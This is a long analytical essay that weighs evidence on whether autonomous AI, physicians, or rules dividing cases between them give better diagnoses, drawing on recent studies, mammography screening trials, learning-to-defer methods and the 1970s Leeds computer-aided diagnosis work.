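In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which reaches a conclusion like Meehl's about large language models. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who has invested in OpenAI and in the online clinic Curai Health, and his son Neal Khosla, who runs Curai. Their argument goes roughly like this:

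1. Language models already match or beat physicians at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because the models are improving quickly while physicians who rely on them may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI working together.
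4. So in these tasks, physicians who stay involved in order to correct the AI's errors will probably make care worse.

The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, but they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Their view implies that a radiologist should, for now, stay involved in diagnosing the man with the opacity.

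The argument depends most on the third premise, since the first two alone would show only that doctors should use AI. The essay supports this premise with reviews of experiments on human-AI teams. Emanuel also defends it in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), arguing that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

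The radiologist who corrected two errors and spoiled three correct results had the same problem, and the break-even point has a general formula. Let *e* be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of the model's correct results that she spoils. If all errors are equally bad, her review helps only when *c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*), or:

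*c* / *s* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a clinician who reviews its results must be at least 19 times as likely to correct a wrong result as to spoil a right one to avoid lowering its accuracy. With Emanuel's figure of 99.9 per cent accuracy, she must be at least 999 times as likely.

That is a demanding standard, but it doesn't depend on how accurate the doctor is when she works alone. She could be much worse than the model overall and still improve on it if she intervenes only when she has good grounds, such as a broken leg. The third premise is therefore a claim about how doctors behave, and it could hold for only some tasks or ways of working.

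The chess comparison in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) illustrates the point, though perhaps not as intended. The essay reports that the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, that an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and that by 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. If so, human partners may have remained useful for as long as 12 years after humans stopped winning on their own. Chess also favours the machine, because the whole position is on the board and the human partner has no contextual information to add.

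### Models against unaided physicians

There is now a good deal of evidence for the first premise. Peter Brodeur and his colleagues at Harvard and Stanford published one of the most careful comparisons in Science in April 2026. They randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital (Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*). OpenAI's o1-preview and two attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) gave diagnoses at three stages: on arrival, at first contact with a doctor, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two doctors then scored the answers without knowing which came from the model.

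The gap between the model and the physicians was widest on arrival, when the least information was available. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that, from the triage notes, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67 per cent of cases, against 55 and 50 per cent for the two physicians. The blinding seems to have worked, since one doctor correctly identified which lists of diagnoses came from the AI only 15 per cent of the time and the other 3 per cent. These rates are presumably so low because the doctors could also answer that they couldn't tell. With 76 patients, the model's lead over the better physician is about nine cases, so some of it could be due to chance. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* reports that the same model also reached 78 per cent on the difficult cases that the New England Journal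 of Medicine publishes.

The second major study, published in Nature in 2026, tested MIRA, a system that works through a simulated electronic health record by itself, asking questions and ordering tests to reach a diagnosis. On 311 emergency cases, MIRA was right in 87.8 per cent and physicians in 78.1 per cent. The difference, about 30 cases, is too large to attribute to chance. MIRA also requested more of the relevant procedures (53.5 per cent against 38.3). Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* treats the result as a sign of capability but not of readiness, and the study's design supports this view. The cases covered only eight diagnoses. The ten physicians specialised in internal medicine, radiology and blood cancer, not emergency medicine. The simulated patient's answers came from the discharge summary, which a doctor had written after the diagnosis was known.

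The JAMA essay also cites results that favour AI more heavily. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, whereas 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of 302 of those cases. On 56 hard cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians were, and its testing costs were 19.1 per cent lower. But the physicians in the Microsoft study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which they could normally consult about a difficult case.

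Critics have pointed out that all these models are out of date, but this helps the essay's argument more than it hurts it. If an old model beat physicians, its successors very likely can too, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer ones. The essay can therefore reasonably give little weight to a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, since, according to epocrates, 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT.

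A more serious limitation is that the physicians and the model in Brodeur's study worked from the same written record. This is a fair test of which reasons better from given facts, the comparison Meehl wanted, but it can't show what is lost when no doctor sees the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the models are very good at integrating information that a physician has curated, but not at examining a patient, hearing the hesitation in his voice or calling other people to find out more. These studies also didn't test calibration, so they don't show whether a model's probabilities are good enough to compare with a threshold.

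### Simulated cases and real patients

According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, John Whyte, the chief executive of the AMA, objects that many of the studies behind the essay are simulations, many are not blinded, and not all support its thesis. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it gives a hospital no reason to act on it yet. Emanuel has a better answer to the physician Eric Topol, who similarly complains that the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that only a few studies took place in real clinics, and told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds such testing back.

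Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, makes a different objection, which would stand even if every case were real. Most of the studies in the essay measure processes, and hospitals have learned from decades of measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, that improving them does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model that advised clinicians improved the diagnoses and treatment plans they wrote down but did not reduce treatment failure.

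The Kenyan trial is hard to use as evidence against the essay, because clinicians made the decisions in it. Emanuel could say that they weakened the effect of the model's advice, and the result would be consistent with that. But Ranji's general point still holds, and it applies to doctors as well. A more accurate diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment and the treatment works, so a model's advantage in a study of diagnosis is an upper limit on what patients can expect to gain from it through better diagnosis.

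The sharpest dispute over real patients is whether a model can get the facts from them. Robert Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts. He doubts that patients can supply them, because they usually don't know which details matter. He cites a 2026 Oxford study in which a language model did much worse at diagnosis when lay people described the case than when it received the written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the participants were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of his life and told the model that it was a "bad headache", which they say a person who had the headache would not have done.

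They have a point, but it also weakens their own evidence, a study of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients. Physicians rated AMIE well above doctors at drawing out the main complaint (97 per cent favourable against 50). However, the patients in that study were actors, who were also describing symptoms they didn't have. The actors had at least learned their parts, so the AMIE study may well be the better of the two, but neither study shows what happens when the patient is frightened or confused.

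Their strongest evidence comes from a study of 461 real visits to an online clinic, which Zeltzer and colleagues published in the Annals of Internal Medicine. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and recommended a treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. Expert reviewers rated 77 per cent of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67 per cent of the physicians'. This answers the complaint about curated facts, at least for the common problems that people take to an online clinic. The study is weaker evidence that the physicians made the AI's decisions worse, because nobody recorded whether they had looked at its recommendations, and the reviewers knew which recommendations were the AI's.

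Wachter also argues that doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, adds that the person who comforts a patient need not be the person who decides. A nurse with a good bedside manner could visit the patient at home while the AI chooses the drugs. I don't think Wachter's analogy answers this, since it shows only that patients will want people around them.

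The patient's values are harder to hand over to a model. NDTV describes two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have treatment now, at the risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or put it off. A model that decided alone would have to find out each man's threshold. There is no obvious reason it couldn't ask, but the studies of diagnostic accuracy did not test whether it asks well.

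### Licences and systems that already decide alone

Khosla's follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, is more modest and asks Americans to be willing to experiment with models that put AI in control. Even experiments would need permission, and Wachter, despite his doubts about the JAMA essay, has joined Emanuel and their colleague Bergman in proposing that autonomous clinical AI should be licensed. A licence does more than device clearance because it defines what its holder may do for patients, and the authority that granted it can revoke it.

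The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a model law for American states that shows what such a licence might involve. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September 2026 version. A company would receive a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The most autonomous systems could diagnose and prescribe with no human supervision of individual cases. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions this year but did not pass them.

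*Beyond the Exam* objects to this whole approach, arguing that tests can show whether an AI performs like a physician but not whether anyone can hold it accountable like one. The Cicero bill partly answers this objection by making the company a health care provider with a legal relationship to the patient, so there would be somebody to sue. The bill's automatic licence is much harder to defend, because the argument for letting a model decide alone rests entirely on evidence that it performs well, and if the state office were slow, a company could begin without any.

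A few systems already act within narrow limits without a clinician reviewing each case. The oldest is the automated defibrillator found in public places such as railway stations. It checks an unconscious person's heart rhythm and allows a shock only if one can correct that rhythm, and a bystander cannot override it.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, from photographs taken in an ordinary doctor's surgery. It has since authorised two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it instructs them either to see an eye specialist or to come back for another test in 12 months. In the trial that led to its authorisation, it had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent, so it missed about one in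 eight people with the disease. That is tolerable largely because retinopathy, unlike a bleed in the brain, usually progresses slowly enough that the next test gives a second chance to catch it.

Two other systems manage treatment after a doctor has made the diagnosis. UpDoc, which the agency cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold its advice or send the patient to get help. Utah's pilot of autonomous prescribing began in January 2026 with renewals of about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could issue later ones on its own.

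## The view that each case should go to whichever decides it better

IDx-DR and the AI in Utah's prescribing pilot decide alone, but only for patients or medicines chosen in advance. A delegation rule uses the model's output to choose, for each patient, whether the model, the clinician, or the clinician aided by the model should decide. People who favour such rules don't need to know whether the model or the clinician is better overall, because a clinician who is less accurate than the model on average may still be more accurate on a tenth of the cases.

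### What each choice costs

The rule compares expected losses. Let *p* be the probability of disease among patients with a given model output. C_FN and C_FP are again the costs of a missed disease and a false alarm. A model that decides alone acts when *p* is above the threshold, so:

loss if the model decides = *p* × C_FN or (1 − *p*) × C_FP, whichever is smaller

Suppose the clinician misses a share *m* of the patients with the disease, raises a false alarm for a share *f* of those without it, and spends time that costs *t*. Then:

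loss if the clinician decides = *p* × *m* × C_FN + (1 − *p*) × *f* × C_FP + *t*

The same formula applies to the aided clinician, but *m*, *f* and *t* then describe how she performs when she can see the model's output. For each output, the rule is to choose the option with the smallest loss.

In a hypothetical example, a missed disease counts as a loss of 1,000, a false alarm as 500 and a clinician's reading as 10. The clinician misses 30 per cent of diseased patients and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of healthy ones. The threshold for acting is a disease probability of 500 / 1,500, or 33 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, the model does not act, and its average loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The clinician's average loss is 6 from missed disease, 24.5 from false alarms and 10 for the reading, a total of 40.5, so the model should decide. At 40 per cent, the model acts and its average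 loss is 0.6 × 500 = 300, compared with 145 for the clinician, so the clinician should decide.

| Probability of disease | Loss if the model decides | Loss if the clinician decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 40.5 | Model |
| 6% | 60 | 51.5 | Clinician |
| 40% | 300 | 145 | Clinician |
| 80% | 100 | 255 | Model |

The two losses are equal at 4.8 per cent and at 60 per cent, so the clinician should take the cases between those limits and the model should take the rest. If her time were free, the lower limit would fall only to 3.4 per cent, because most of her loss at 2 per cent comes from false alarms.

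Suppose that, among patients with a 40 per cent probability of disease, seeing the model's output cut the clinician's misses from 30 to 20 per cent of those who have the disease. Her loss would fall from 145 to about 105, so she should see the output. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, however, Agarwal and colleagues found that under the best rule, cases seldom went to a radiologist who had seen the model's output.

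The limits also depend on whose costs go into the formula. A patient who considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm would set the cost of a missed disease at 4,500. At a probability of 2 per cent, the expected cost would then be 90 if the model decided his case and 61.5 if the clinician did. A hospital that uses one set of costs for everybody will send some cases to the wrong one of the two, judged by the patients' own costs, even if every probability is right.

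The probabilities may also be wrong. If 6 per cent of the patients whose output is "2 per cent" really have the disease, leaving them to the model costs 60 per patient, not 20, while sending them to the clinician would cost 51.5. The clinician should then decide these cases, but the rule still leaves them to the model because it uses only the model's output. Hospitals do have this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service and then ran it live at 12 sites. The live patients or conditions differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the model's thresholds.

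### Learning the rule from past decisions

To use the rule, a hospital must know how often its clinicians err at each level of the model's output. It can learn this from past cases that record both the correct diagnosis and the clinician's decision. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a method that jointly trains a classifier to make diagnoses and a "rejector" to decide when to pass a case to the expert.

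Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. For each case the model divides a total of 1 among the answers, and training adjusts the shares to make this quantity as small as possible over the old cases:

loss = −log(share on the true diagnosis) − *r* × log(share on "defer")

Here *r* is 1 if the expert was right about the case and 0 if she was wrong. Suppose that for patients of a certain kind the disease has probability *p* and the expert is right with probability *a*. The loss is smallest when the shares are *p* / (1 + *a*) for disease, (1 − *p*) / (1 + *a*) for no disease and *a* / (1 + *a*) for "defer". "Defer" therefore gets the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. If the model puts the probability of disease at 70 per cent and the expert is right about 80 per cent of such patients, the shares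 are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, and the case goes to the expert.

"Consistent" in the title means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this convenient quantity leads to the rule that makes the fewest errors. Training the two parts together also means that the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep, rather than also learning those the expert handles well.

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) extended the method in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* by adding an estimate of how uncertain the model is about each patient. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, their version deferred 36 per cent of patients, compared with 69 per cent for the older method, with the same F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with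 Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work on choosing among several experts, missing expert answers and controlling how the work is distributed.

A hospital that buys an approved diagnostic model usually can't retrain it, though. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed a system for that situation, which Nature Medicine published in 2023. They called it CoDoC, and it adds a deferral rule to a finished model without altering it:

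1. The hospital collects past cases, and for each one records the model's score, the clinicians' verdict and the truth (for cancer, the result of biopsy and follow-up).
2. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, separately for those whom the clinicians called positive and negative. It smooths these distributions so that a few odd cases don't shift the rule.
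3. From the four curves it calculates, at every score, how much better the model does than the clinicians.
4. The scores at which the clinicians do better become the deferral region.
5. When a new patient's score falls in that region, the clinicians read the image without the model. Otherwise the model's result stands.

"Better" in the third step depends on a weight λ for sensitivity and 1 − λ for specificity. Apart from the cost of time, this is the delegation rule again, with

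λ / (1 − λ) = (prevalence × C_FN) / ((1 − prevalence) × C_FP)

In CoDoC's British test data, 414 of 25,856 women had cancer, so giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight would treat a missed cancer as about 61 times as bad as a false alarm.

Those women had mammograms at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares CoDoC with that system, with single American radiologists, and with radiologists in Dhaka who used chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

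| Setting | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, UK, two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| Breast, New York, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, third manufacturer's model | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |

In the British data, CoDoC cut the readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25 per cent fewer false positives than double reading, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20 per cent.

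The New York result is the most striking, because the model there was much worse than the radiologists but still improved on their results when it decided the right cases. It is also the least certain, because the test set contained only about 30 cancers, and missing one more would have lowered the sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

All five commercial tuberculosis models beat the radiologists, yet three of them improved when CoDoC sent some films to those same radiologists. The two strongest models did not improve. To test whether a better rule might have helped, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn up to ten deferral regions from the test data itself, and the gain was still close to zero. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

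Who reads the case first also matters. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared both orders on chest X-rays with signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent when the model read first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, and 82.4 per cent when the physician read first and deferred to the model. The model alone reached 84.7 per cent. The margins of error overlap, but the results would fit with physicians being poor at recognising which of their own readings are doubtful.

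Dividing cases between clinicians and AI can greatly reduce clinicians' workload when the two have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early scarring of the liver. A rule that divided the scans between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74 to 92 per cent.

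CoDoC was tested on decisions that clinicians had already made, so no radiologist read a film knowing that a rule had selected it for her. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

### Allowing for how people respond to the model

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to predict how people would perform under an untested rule. They measured a single function, V(*x*), which is the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated probability of *x* from the model. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it needs no other information about how people think.

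A model that decides alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If V(*x*), the accuracy of people who see *x*, is lower than that, the model should decide. Otherwise the person should. Suppose people who see a probability of 95 per cent classify 88 per cent of those cases correctly. They would be right 95 per cent of the time if they followed the model, so the model should decide these cases. When the rule automates a case to improve accuracy, it is therefore because people make poor use of good information in such cases.

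The researchers tested the approach by having online participants fact-check statements. In the first stage, each participant saw 30 statements with GPT-4o's probability for each, which was enough to estimate V. In the second stage, other rules decided which statements participants received and how much they learned about the model's estimate. The researchers had predicted the accuracy of five of these rules, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

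The best rule let the model decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the model's probability. Hiding that probability made almost no difference, although seeing it helped people considerably when they had to decide every case themselves. So most of the rule's benefit came from dividing the cases between the model and people, and hardly any came from showing people the probability.

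Because V describes people and not a particular model, the researchers could also calculate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best rule still sent people a substantial share of statements, though far fewer than before, but it was only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. If the same holds for diagnosis, the case for delegation will weaken as models improve, unless clinicians keep contributing information that models lack.

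The approach may predict accuracy less well in diagnosis, because it assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people are told. That assumption fails when they see much the same evidence as the model. For example, a radiologist whose own reading always matches the model's output can only guess if she is told 50 per cent because the output is exactly 50. But if she is told 50 per cent because half of the films in the batch have an output of 0 and half an output of 100, she can tell from her own reading which kind she has, and she is always right. In the fact-checking experiment the overlap was small, with correlations between human and AI assessments of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The overlap is likely to be much larger when a radiologist and a model examine the same X-ray.

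### One reader or two in breast screening

The largest trials of delegation come from mammography, where many European programmes have every examination read twice. A second reading finds few additional cancers when the chance of cancer is very low, so a model can help by selecting the examinations that need one.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to standard double reading or to screening with a model called Transpara. The model scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those with the highest scores. It never decided a case alone, since one radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10.

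Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported that radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 against 109,692). The radiologists also found more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women. The false-positive rate was nearly the same in both groups.

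Some cancers grow too slowly ever to do harm, so finding more cancers is not obviously good. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, so the trial shows that halving the number of readings for most mammograms did not make screening appreciably worse.

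Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* claims fewer missed cancers in its title, but the counts were 82 with AI and 93 without. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so the trial does not show that screening improved on this measure. Sensitivity did rise, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, with specificity at 98.5 per cent in both groups. However, sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, even harmless ones. They found 76 more, of which 23 were still confined to where they began. Some of the rest would presumably have been found at the next screening, and the women may have benefited from earlier treatment, but a two-year follow-up cannot show whether they did.

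The trial also tested two uses of the model at once. Marking suspicious areas may explain the extra cancers found, while sorting the cases explains the fewer readings. As evidence for delegation alone, the trial supports the modest claim that one radiologist with a model's help can replace two for most women. Many Swedish regions have begun to work this way, according to Lund University.

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) comes closer to letting the model decide, though only in a calculation. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms in pairs. A model from the company Vara, which employs some of the researchers, tagged 57 per cent of examinations as "normal". If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5 per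 cent to be clear, a "safety net" showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The model gave no assessment of the rest.

Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They also recalled slightly fewer women. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted its suggestion 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer.

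These rates warrant more caution than MASAI's because the radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. Some read the "normal" examinations with it and then switched to their usual program for the others, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. Without the correction, the rates are 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported gain depends on whether they modelled the radiologists' choices correctly. But they tested their method on simulated data and in several alternative analyses, and the result held.

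They then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 57 per cent less to read and the recall rate would have been 15 per cent lower than in the comparison group, while detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 "normal" examinations in the AI group would have been missed. To find those 20, radiologists recalled 1,905 women, which means about 94 needless recalls and 15,500 readings per cancer. At the average of 39 seconds that radiologists spent on a "normal" examination, the readings alone took about 170 hours per cancer. Whether finding these cancers justifies the recalls and reading time depends on C_FN and on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

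### Error rates that depend on the cases

A delegation rule works only if the clinician's error rates are accurate for the particular kind of case, and hospitals usually have only averages. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a good record over past cases does not establish whom to rely on in the present one, and that an overall gain can hide failures in a subgroup. CoDoC had this problem with women over 70, for whom the diagnostic model gave many more false alarms than the radiologists did. CoDoC sent more of these women to radiologists, even without being given their ages, but still did not outperform radiologists working alone.

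The worked example assumed that the clinician misses 30 per cent of diseased patients whatever the model's output. She probably misses more when the output is low, because a diseased patient with an output of 2 per cent is likely to have an image that shows little, and she is looking at the same image. If the true risk at that output is 6 per cent and she misses 60 per cent of the diseased patients, her loss is 69.5 and the model's is 60, so the case should stay with the model after all. But if she has a referral letter that the model lacks, she may miss fewer than 30 per cent. Only a record of her decisions on such patients can show how many she misses.

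A tempting shortcut is to follow whichever party is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration (2024)* proves that this carries no guarantee, even if both parties' probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Any fixed way of turning their probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can end up less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it in effect always follows the same one. An invented clinic with 115 patients shows how:

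| Model's probability | Clinician's probability | Patients | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | All ill |
| 90% | 33% | 10 | All healthy |
| 33% | 90% | 10 | All healthy |
| 33% | 33% | 5 | All ill |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives 100 patients a 90 per cent chance of being ill, and 90 of them are ill. Each gives another 15 patients a 33 per cent chance, and 5 of them are ill. If each party classifies anyone above 50 per cent as ill, each makes 15 errors. Following the more confident party produces 25 errors, because the more confident party is wrong whenever the two disagree.

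A rule based on the clinic's records would do far better. The clinician is right about all 100 patients to whom the model gives 90 per cent, so she should decide those cases and the model should decide the other 15, which would result in 5 errors. Most people would try the opposite and leave the model the cases in which its confidence is highest. The theorem doesn't rule out rules like this one, because they use knowledge of how the two parties' errors are related, which confidence alone doesn't provide.

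Even good records of clinicians' performance come from when they read every case. Once a model removes the easy cases, a radiologist who used to see one cancer in every 150 films may see one in 20, and she may become quicker to call something suspicious. Suppose her misses fall from 30 to 20 per cent and her false alarms rise from 5 to 15 per cent. At a probability of 8 per cent, her loss rises from 57 to 95. The model's loss is 80, so the rule should send her the case under the old figures but not under the new ones. CoDoC was tested on replayed decisions, which could not reveal such a change. MASAI measured what happened after the work had changed, which is one reason its results count for more, although its radiologists still saw every woman's images at least once.

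A hospital can deal with part of this by measuring the error rates again after the rule comes into force. It would also have to keep giving clinicians a random sample of the cases that the model normally decides. Otherwise it would soon have no current figures for how well clinicians handle those cases, and it could not tell if an error rate of 2 per cent had risen to 6.

Being sent a case is also evidence about whether the patient has the disease. Suppose 1 per cent of all patients have it, but 15 per cent of those whom the rule sends to the clinician do. The referral then multiplies the odds of disease by about 17 before she has looked at the film. If she doesn't know how the rule works, she will start from too low a probability. If she does know, she may count the same pale patch twice, once because it made the model send her the film and again because she sees it herself. In the fact-checking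 experiment, Agarwal and colleagues dealt with the first problem by telling participants the average probability for the cases they received, even when they hid the model's estimate for each one.

A reassuring signal can also do harm. In PRAIM, radiologists who used the software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those the model had left unclassified. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 "normal" examinations, whereas pairs of radiologists who reported without the software found 0.23. These rates rest on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' habit of switching programs may account for some of the difference. But if the tag made them less careful, a full reading would have found more than 20 cancers, or about 36 at the other group's rate, and leaving those examinations to the model would have missed more cancers than the calculation allowed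 for.

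## The view that the clinician should supply a probability and a formula should combine it with the model's

When a delegation rule leaves a case to the model, anything the clinician knows about that patient goes unused. A hospital could avoid this by asking the clinician for a probability in every case and using a formula to combine it with the model's. Some of the oldest evidence on what clinicians should contribute to such a formula comes from Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his team tested a computer in a busy surgical unit in 1971.

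*Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes a terminal in the department, linked to a computer that applied Bayes' rule to each patient's findings and displayed a probability for each diagnosis. The system covered seven diagnoses for sudden abdominal pain, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, which has no apparent cause. For each diagnosis, it took the proportion of past patients who had that diagnosis and multiplied it by the proportion of those patients who had each of the new patient's findings. Suppose 30 per cent of past patients had appendicitis and 50 per cent had non-specific pain. If 80 per cent of those with appendicitis were tender in the lower right of the abdomen, but only 20 per cent of those with non-specific pain, a new patient with that tenderness would be 2.4 times as likely to have appendicitis as non-specific pain (0.3 × 0.8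 against 0.5 × 0.2).

The team ran the system on 304 patients and kept its results from the doctors. The computer's most probable diagnosis was right in 91.8 per cent of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent. The computer worked from what a registrar, a surgeon still in training, found on first examining the patient, whereas the senior doctor often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. Its advantage must have come from how it combined the findings rather than from better information, as in Meehl's comparisons.

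But the formula required the frequency of each finding in each disease, and collecting those figures from patients took a long time. Some researchers proposed asking doctors for estimates instead. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, tested this on 472 patients by running the system once with frequencies from 600 past cases and once with estimates from six clinicians. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979) reports that the system was 91.1 per cent accurate with the records and 82.2 per cent accurate with the estimates. Using the estimates therefore doubled the number of errors, from about 42 patients to about 84.

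Hasman writes in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that people concluded at the time that large surveys of real patients were still necessary. Rogers and colleagues cite other studies with conflicting results. In one from 1974, accuracy fell from 84 per cent with records to below 70 per cent with physicians' estimates, but in one from 1971, estimates did as well as records and cost less to collect. Even in Leeds, the version that used the clinicians' estimates was about as accurate as the senior doctors had been in the earlier trial. This fits Goldberg's finding that a formula can equal or beat the experts whose judgements went into it.

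### Findings, general likelihoods and a probability for one patient

Leaper's six clinicians supplied general likelihoods, such as how often people with appendicitis feel sick, not how likely a particular patient was to have appendicitis. His result therefore doesn't show that clinicians should never be asked for probabilities. A clinician can also supply findings, such as a patient's rigid abdomen, and leave all the probabilities to the computer.

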